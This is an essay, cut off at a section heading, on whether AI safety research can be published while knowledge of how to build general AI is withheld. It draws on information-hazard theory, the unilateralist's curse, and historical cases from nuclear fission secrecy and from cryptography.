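# Publishing AI Safety Research While Withholding How to Build General AI

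## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one. Many researchers fear that such a system might act in ways its makers never intended and cause worldwide harm, even human extinction. AI safety is the field that studies this risk and looks for ways to make advanced systems do what their designers want.

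A paper on why AGI might go wrong, or on how to test it, seems worth sharing with everyone who might build it, but a paper on how to build it faster may not be. Some people who fear AGI therefore favour "selective publicity", a policy of spreading safety knowledge as widely as possible while keeping construction knowledge from spreading. Safety knowledge covers the risks of advanced AI and the methods for controlling it. Construction knowledge is whatever helps someone build more capable general AI, such as algorithms, training methods, code and trained weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it behaves). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has applied a version of the policy to its own research.

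### Origins of the terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea *differential technological development*. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that any ban would hold against a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Because people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, Bostrom recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should be developed ahead of biological weapons.

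Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive of bans. People are right to fit door locks even though locks do not stop a determined burglar. Similarly, secrecy about AI is worthwhile because it gains time, though few people expect it to last for ever.

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in general, under the name *differential intellectual progress*. A wiki entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong defines it as prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, the plan is for work on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of safety to outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AI comes before arbitrary superhuman AI. Neither term is specific to publication, since a government that funded safety research and let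 everyone publish everything would also be practising differential progress. Selective publicity is the version that works through what authors release.

The remaining term is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. The risk still has to be weighed against the benefits of knowing, and Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

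### The five premises

The argument for selective publicity runs as follows.

1. People must work out how to make AGI safe before anyone builds it.
2. Published construction knowledge brings AGI closer, or helps careless builders.
3. Published safety knowledge helps whoever builds AGI.
4. Authors can tell the two kinds of knowledge apart well enough to treat them differently.
5. Withholding construction knowledge delays other builders by long enough to matter.

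The argument assumes that safety knowledge helps people and that knowledge of how to build general AI does some harm. Without the first premise, the argument would only support secrecy, and without the second there would be no reason to withhold anything. Both premises are claims about how research works and how researchers behave, and either could be false.

The argument for putting safety first is that an unsafe AGI takes less research to build than a safe one. According to *Differential intellectual progress*, a builder can make an unsafe AGI with AGI research alone, but a safe one also requires a theory of safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if racing developers replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety work. The argument would fail if AGI were no more dangerous than other technologies, a view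 that Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report and doubt in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, or if builders could fix an AGI's faults after switching it on. Extra time is also worth less if safety researchers can do little until they have nearly finished systems to study. This is a real concern because much safety research consists of evaluating the risks of AI systems, as *Against racing to AGI* notes.

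Whether publishing knowledge of how to build AGI does harm depends on what limits builders. If they are short of computing power, money or engineers, one more paper makes little difference, and it makes none if every serious builder already knows the method. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an argument that AGI would be safer if it came earlier, so people should invest in it while hardware and tools are still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual. That argument has become weaker with each improvement in hardware since then.

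Safety knowledge helps only if developers use it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses the "safety tax", meaning the added complexity and lost capability that a developer accepts by using a safety method, and expects developers to adopt methods with a low tax. The paper's own technique adds artificial text to the training data a developer is already using, with a marginal effect on general abilities. A method with a high tax might go unused by the careless developers who most need it. A greater danger is that malicious people might also use safety methods, since a system that reliably does what its owner wants will do so for a malicious owner too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of that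 risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives a similar warning about deliberate misuse. Neither paper argues for stopping the research, so their evidence bears on how freely to publish safety methods, not on whether the methods are worth having.

The two kinds of knowledge are hard to tell apart. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. A missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because he thought it would help against other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today. If Bostrom, who coined the term "differential technological development", could class AI as protective, an author deciding whether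 to publish a single paper can hardly expect to judge better.

Some research is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to draw the ability out of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some of this testing as an area where rival developers share an interest, but adds that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Published safety work can also be used to make AI systems more capable, which is called spillover. The premise requires only that authors sort knowledge "well enough", so scattered mistakes do not refute it. It fails if the results that authors misclassify do more damage than the rest of the policy prevents.

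Withholding a result causes no delay if other people reach it without access to the original work, which is called independent discovery, or if they get it by leak or theft. Withholding may also delay the wrong people, a concern reflected in the title of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models when to release trained weights to the public. Any time lost by safety researchers must be subtracted from the delay to AGI. If keeping a method secret delays AGI by twelve months, but safety researchers who could have used the method lose five, the net gain is seven months. If they lose fifteen, the policy has made matters worse. Defenders of openness think the loss to safety research is large. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, draws on the long dispute over open-source security tools, which serve attackers and defenders alike, and concludes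 that society can gain from such dual-use tools. Its example from AI is GemmaScope, a public set of tools for studying what happens inside a model.

### Kinds of disclosure and of withholding

"Publishing" covers releases of very different sorts, and a rival builder gains something different from each.

| What a developer discloses | What another builder gains |
|---|---|
| An idea | A direction worth trying, with the details still to work out |
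| A method | A recipe, which saves failed experiments |
| Code | A working version of the recipe, which saves engineering |
| Trained weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it |
| A system's abilities | Proof that something is possible |
| A safety method | A way to test or control a system, and perhaps to make it more useful |
| Plans | A rival's intentions and timing, as a reason to prepare or to hurry |

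Bostrom names several of these dangers. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. In AI, the obvious counterparts are code and weights. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a skilled reader can develop without further help. Bostrom adds that even a demonstration can help, because people are more likely to succeed in repeating something if they know it can be done. A company that demonstrates a new system without explaining it therefore still shows its competitors that such a system is possible. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who means harm has many options to search through, and a defender who publicly discusses the most worrying ones shortens the search. This is an argument against the publicity half of the policy, since safety researchers spend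 much of their time describing what powerful AI could do.

The strictest way for an author to withhold a result is not to publish it, and sometimes not even to reveal that it exists. An author can also delay publication, for example until defenders have repaired a flaw, or redact the details that would let a reader repeat the finding. Limited circulation means sending the full result only to chosen readers. AI developers can similarly let people use a system without handing it over. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that outsiders should reach AI systems engaged in sensitive research only through monitored online interfaces, after identity checks and with audits of the exchanges. A legal ban takes the choice away from the author. The proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy collect include review boards that would restrict AGI research while encouraging work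 on safety, and a treaty with a mechanism for overseeing scientific publications. Bostrom also mentions investing less in discovering the information, so that there is less to hide.

Withholding has drawbacks besides lost research. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that it is valuable and try harder to find it. Secrecy also benefits the people who keep it. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and when a company declines to publish, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being careful or protecting its business. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a four-level ladder of disclosure that separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. A developer could then support a safety claim without revealing how to copy the system, and claims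 that inform a decision to deploy it would have to meet the full set of requirements. But the ladder covers trade secrets as well as dangerous information, so outsiders would still have some reason to suspect a commercial motive.

### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers who accept the whole argument and care only about the common good may still publish too much, because of the *unilateralist's curse*. The term dates back at least to a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*. The published account is Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

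Imagine that several researchers have each found the same training method. Each will publish it if, and only if, publication looks good for the world. In fact it would do harm; call its true value −1. Nobody can see that value. Each researcher forms an estimate with a random error, which averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 and has no connection with anyone else's error. A researcher wrongly favours publication when the error is greater than +1, and the probability of that, *p*, is about 0.16. With *N* researchers, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

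1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The chance that someone publishes is 16% with one researcher, about 50% with four, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the example is greedy, and the estimates are right on average. But one release is enough, so publication depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high when there are many. A release also can't be undone.

The argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. Researchers who have read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, a group of ten would be no more likely to publish than one researcher alone. But the model also leaves out a motive to publish, since scientists win honours for being first.

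The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a decision. Suppose a safety paper has a true value of +1 and needs the consent of five managers, each of whom judges it with the same random error. The chance that at least one refuses is 58%. A laboratory that gives many people a veto over publication will therefore tend to withhold safety findings it ought to share. Selective publicity has to guard against this error as well as the release of construction knowledge that ought to be withheld, which tends to happen when anyone in a field may publish.

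Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. The natural first step is to talk it over, but discussing a dangerous result already spreads it. A researcher can instead require a higher estimated value before publishing. If the true values of results vary around zero with the same spread as the errors, two researchers do best to publish only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only when it exceeds 1. Setting the threshold requires some idea of how many others have the result, which a researcher working in secret may lack. The simplest remedy, described in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought", is to follow a rule or a majority vote while keeping one's own opinion.

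One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, makes this objection and adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of the point, but answer that the successes of lone actors may be easier to remember than the failures. They also argue that defiance may have done good in the past because scholars were far too deferential, which is no longer so clearly true of scientists. Their remedy of deferring to national law has a gap that matters more for AI. It settles the question only within one country, so governments end up in the same position as the researchers, and the government with the most favorable view of publication is the most likely to allow it.

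## Nuclear physics: secrecy about fission and the bomb, 1939 to 1979

In 1939, physicists faced a problem now called the unilateralist's curse. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process soon called fission. If each split nucleus releases enough new neutrons, these will split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and the energy could drive a power station or a bomb. More than one laboratory could look for the extra neutrons, and any one of them could end secrecy by publishing its results.

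### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. British physicists were unenthusiastic, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They disliked secrecy, suspected that Szilard was after money, and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the chain reaction, since nobody then knew of a nucleus that could sustain one.

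When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought it was cautious to play down a chain reaction as an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning of bombs and promising a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris on other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

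The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, but Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold them. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the most important number. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to help, and Niels Bohr did too, despite his doubts.

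Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in openness among scientists, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They expected nuclear power much sooner and feared losing the money to develop it if somebody else published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result.

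On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. George Thomson warned the British government, and German physicists sent two separate letters to theirs. Katja Grace, whose case study of Szilard is the subject of MIRI's *New report* (2015), concluded that the French publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

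Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success". Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing this difficult experiment, so a joint silence might have held for a while. But the discovery of fission was public, the first French paper was out, and newspapers were already writing about atomic explosions. Silence would probably have gained months. The French refusal only partly fits the unilateralist's curse, because Joliot-Curie's group had its own reasons to publish, besides estimating the danger differently.

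### The journals close, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans did not. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on reactors and asked the editor not to print it. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb.

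Then, in June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not seen its connection to fission. Three able physicists had now produced construction knowledge without recognising it, which is a problem for any policy that relies on authors to identify which of their own results to withhold.

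The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain, and it helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, the new chairman of a small committee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. The withheld papers were to appear later, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the plan covered all American fission research, with no government involvement. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

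Breit's plan and Szilard's both protected an author's claim to be first, but Breit's succeeded where Szilard's had failed, partly because of its timing. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed the consent of only a few editors, through whom nearly every important American physics paper had to pass, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree.

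The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), calls the campaign only a modest success but considers it Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the patent and the letter that Einstein signed. The campaign got physicists thinking about security and created their first serious system for reviewing publications, which later became part of the army's secrecy regime.

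### The graphite episode

The best case for thinking that secrecy changed the war concerns a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made by the ton. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite look very promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, took Szilard's side.

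In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in the best graphite that German industry made in bulk, and got 9.2. To separate the carbon's share from that of its impurities, they burned some graphite and found that the ash accounted for 1.7. That left 7.5 for the carbon, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. But the graphite contained boron, a powerful absorber of neutrons, and much of it had escaped during the burning, so the figure for impurities was too low. Germany continued with heavy water but never had enough. Weart argues that if Fermi's number had appeared in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

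In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German reports and disagreed. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data because both sides had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

| What was measured or calculated | Absorption, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon: Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
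| Pure carbon: Fermi and Anderson, 1940, unpublished | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon: Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Pure carbon: modern value | 3.2 |
| German estimate of the most a reactor could tolerate, 1940 | 7.8 |
| Bothe's graphite, recalculated | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite of 1942, recalculated | 4.1 |

Bothe was badly wrong about carbon but roughly right about German graphite, which would have required an impractically large reactor. Others soon noticed his mistake. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported the boron in April 1941, and the German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The manufacturer, Siemens, had lost its supply of clean American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the steel industry was desperately short of coke of any kind.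 The army also wanted results soon enough to affect the war. The Americans solved the problem because a Pennsylvania firm had found an unusually pure local coke and the government gave the project's graphite priority over all other orders.

Park and colleagues have the stronger argument. Bothe would have learned from Fermi's number that something in the graphite was absorbing neutrons, but Hanle told the German authorities as much within three months of Bothe's experiment, and the number would not have given Germany any clean coke. However, a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, and Germany might have looked harder for more if it had been confident about carbon that early. But the Americans ordered 250 tons for their first large-scale test, so a small quantity would have been of limited use. Grace also thought that Szilard's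 efforts probably slowed the German project, though perhaps with little effect, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Secrecy hindered research on both sides. The German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. The British adopted French refugees' view that carbon was an unlikely moderator, and publishing Fermi's paper might have corrected it.

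### Flerov notices the silence

In the Soviet Union, the halt in publication drew attention to the work it was meant to hide. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging a Soviet programme.

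It is hard to say how much Flerov's letter achieved, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since the previous autumn. But Flerov could tell without help from spies that fission mattered, because Breit's system, which hid the contents of the papers, had removed the whole subject from the journals at once. Publishing some harmless papers on fission by well-known authors might have made the gap harder to see.

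### Information that is born secret

The people who set up wartime secrecy, including the army's planners, expected most of it to end soon after the war. Some of it ended when the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials allowed it to include what readers needed to understand the project, what people already knew or could work out, and what had no bearing on making bombs. This was a kind of selective publicity, with the government alone deciding what to release.

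Vannevar Bush, who had directed much of America's wartime research, wanted to share the science. He told President Truman in September 1945 that the real secret was in the details of construction and manufacture, and that hiding science from Russia would mean hiding it from most American scientists too. But in February 1946, while Congress was debating a law on atomic energy, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Legislators toughened the bill and changed the title of its section on information from "dissemination" to "control".

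The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data. The 1954 Act defined it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has released. Most secret government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government and has read only public books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule has no obvious parallel elsewhere in American law, and Wellerstein says about three people probably drafted it.

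### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test how well secrecy kept other states from designing a nuclear weapon. The "Nth country" was whichever state might get the bomb next. The laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a weapon powerful enough to matter militarily, using only public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left. The physicists communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. They chose the harder of the two 1945 designs, partly because it was more interesting, and finished after about three person-years of work.

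They didn't build anything. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtained newly declassified records, the laboratory's James Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded. One of the physicists, David Dobson, recalled Frank saying privately that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was not convinced that the design worked. Censors had blacked out the parts of the report that would settle the question, and in the surviving fragments of its critique, Livermore called the designers' confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed at a yield of a few kilotons at most. Frank's briefing, which came to light later, strengthens the case that the design worked, though the calculations remain secret. Either way, the three physicists were well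 placed to succeed. Frank put them in the top quarter of American PhDs in the subject, and unlike the designers of 1945, they had twenty years of published research to draw on and knew that a bomb was possible.

The report's cost estimates may be its most useful part. Design took three person-years. A plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and running it would take several hundred staff and another $10 million a year. Even if secrecy had made the design take ten times as much work, the plutonium would still have been the major expense.

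### The *Progressive* case

The born-secret rule reached a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, had spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission and asked questions. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish his findings to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. It sent a draft to the Department of Energy, which asked a court to stop publication.

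The judge, Robert Warren, granted the injunction. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large, advanced industry. But he thought that it might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys", and that time matters with weapons of mass annihilation. He reasoned that a later court could correct the serious harm to press freedom from wrongly silencing the magazine, but no court could reverse a nuclear war to which publication might contribute. He also thought the public did not need technical details to debate policy.

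The secret then came out through other sources. A researcher for the magazine's side found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government had declassified it by mistake. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that officials' sworn statements had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was correct, which readers could not otherwise have known. Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information on bombs as a hobby, described another design in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published Morland's article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

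The injunction lasted about six months and drew far more attention to the article than publication in a magazine with 40,000 readers could have. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021), raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. There had been a real secret to protect, though. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged graduate students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded.

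### Secrecy or plutonium?

The historian Wellerstein concludes that secrecy has rarely decided who gets the bomb. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) about *Restricted Data*, he attributed the successes and failures of would-be nuclear states to factors such as politics, expense, treaties and sabotage. Written information is seldom enough, because building a bomb also takes practical skill and an enormous industrial plant. Even the Soviet Union, which had detailed reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs, used them mainly to check and guide its own work. Muth (2025) goes further, arguing that custody of fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs) is the main safeguard and that hiding such old knowledge is futile. He presents this as a minority view.

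The strongest evidence against Muth comes from the hydrogen bomb. American scientists worked for years on a design that would not function, until Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better one in 1951. They were among the best-informed weapons designers in the world, but they lacked the right idea. By 1979, about twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had a hydrogen bomb. Many of the others did not want one or could not have afforded it, so this does not prove that secrecy held them back. But a country that already had the materials and the industry could plausibly have saved years by learning the right idea.

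The evidence suggests that the main obstacle to building the first atomic bombs was getting the materials. Germany learned of its mistake about carbon and still could not get clean graphite, and Livermore's physicists designed a bomb with far less effort than a country would need to produce the plutonium for it. The Soviet test of 1949 is weak evidence either way, because spies had already broken the secrecy. Wellerstein allows that a small delay might be worthwhile if diplomats can use the time. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* reports that he prefers physical constraints to attempts to keep people ignorant.

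Wellerstein also told D'Agostino that some technologies are different. The code of a computer virus is already the finished weapon, so no one has to build a factory to make it. Trained AI weights are more like virus code than a bomb design, although running them takes computing power, which is AI's nearest counterpart to fissile material.

Nuclear secrecy did most of its harm to public debate. Wellerstein argues that releasing any one technical fact would rarely have improved democracy, but that the accumulated secrets made people feel the whole subject was off limits. Small groups of officials decided how many weapons to build and how to use them, and most Americans never knew how large the stockpile had become. Yet even the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that firmly opposed secrecy, chose not to publish what it knew about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Its editors could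 still decide to publish the information later, but they could not have undone its publication.

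## Cryptography: official limits on publication and the attacks withheld in 2026

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a secret number, can read it. In public-key cryptography, each user has a public key that anyone can use to scramble a message to them and a private key that unscrambles it.

Anyone who understands a cipher can write it into software, and anyone who knows how to break one needs little else besides computing power. Building a nuclear bomb also takes materials such as plutonium, so secrecy ought to matter more in cryptography than it did with the bomb. Until the 1970s most experts in cryptography worked for governments. In the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the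 idea of public-key cryptography. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, now called RSA.

### The NSA and the academics, 1977 to 1981

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose journal had printed Diffie and Hellman's paper, that it might be breaking American arms-export rules. The rules covered cipher equipment and technical data about it, and foreigners could read the institute's papers and attend its conferences. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry agreed.

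The letter had some effect for a few months. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for one after reading about it in *Scientific American*. At a conference in October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyer thought the students would be more vulnerable than he would if the government prosecuted. The government never prosecuted, and MIT sent out the copies in December. In May 1978 lawyers at the Justice Department privately advised the White House that making academics get a licence to publish on ciphers would violate the First Amendment.

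The government also had a power that did not depend on export. A 1951 law lets the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret, even if they have never taken public money. In April 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler for radios. They faced up to two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions. Davida's university protested, newspapers publicized both cases, and the government withdrew his order in June and Nicolai's in October.

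Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, most of whose members came from universities and professional societies. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, the agency would ask for changes, and authors and journals would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that open research did harm.

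The scheme resembled the one that Gregory Breit ran for uranium papers in 1940, but nearly all the authors then wanted to win the war, and Breit had only a few editors to convince. By 1981 banks and computer companies wanted good ciphers, and many of the researchers were foreign. An episode in 1989 showed that one person who favoured publication could defeat voluntary review, as in the unilateralist's curse. Ralph Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on two new ciphers he had designed. Xerox sent it to the NSA and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But a reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

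### How long the secrets lasted

Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, had discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that it was possible, but didn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the method that Diffie and Hellman later published, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

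| Secret | Found inside | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1970 | 1976 | nearly 7 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | under 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | GCHQ, 1974 | 1976 | nearly 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

Researchers outside GCHQ did not need a leak to find the method, because the spread of computer networks had made it clear that strangers would need some way to share keys. Merkle had devised a cruder scheme as a student in 1974, so even the first gap in the table overstates GCHQ's lead. The agency also did little with that lead, because the computers of the time were too slow to make the method practical.

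These gaps are probably shorter than those for secrets in general, because historians can measure the gap only for secrets that have come out. Any secrets that GCHQ or the NSA still keep would lengthen the average.

### A defence without an explanation

The attack in the last row of the table stayed secret for much longer, although its discoverers had built the defence against it into a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed DES, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for its unclassified data. Banks came to rely on it too. The NSA had advised on the design, and outsiders disliked two features. The key was only 56 bits long, and Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all of the roughly 72 quadrillion possible keys in about a day. The cipher also did much of its scrambling with eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the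 government would fully explain how the designers had chosen these tables, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the outputs. In a weak cipher, some output differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The method soon broke FEAL, a 1987 cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, but it worked surprisingly poorly against DES. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen blocks of text, which no real victim would encrypt for an attacker, and changing the S-boxes usually made DES weaker.

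Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a powerful technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead in cryptography.

This was very close to selective publicity. DES users had the protection for about thirteen years before anyone published the attack. In that time attackers got no hint of what the protection was against, or at least none that anyone publishing openly recognized. The secrecy harmed the designers of FEAL and other ciphers, who built new systems without knowing about an attack that IBM had already learned to stop.

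The critics were wrong about the S-boxes, but they had good reason to be suspicious. According to a declassified internal history, the NSA had tried to get IBM to cut the key to 48 bits, and 56 was a compromise. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The NSA had helped strengthen one part of the cipher and weaken another, and outsiders could not tell which was which because it explained neither. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the field still regards the NSA as a malicious actor, and recalls Edward Snowden's revelations that it had slipped backdoors into standards. An AI company that released a safety method but withheld the reasons for it would be asking for the same kind of trust.

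### Code as speech

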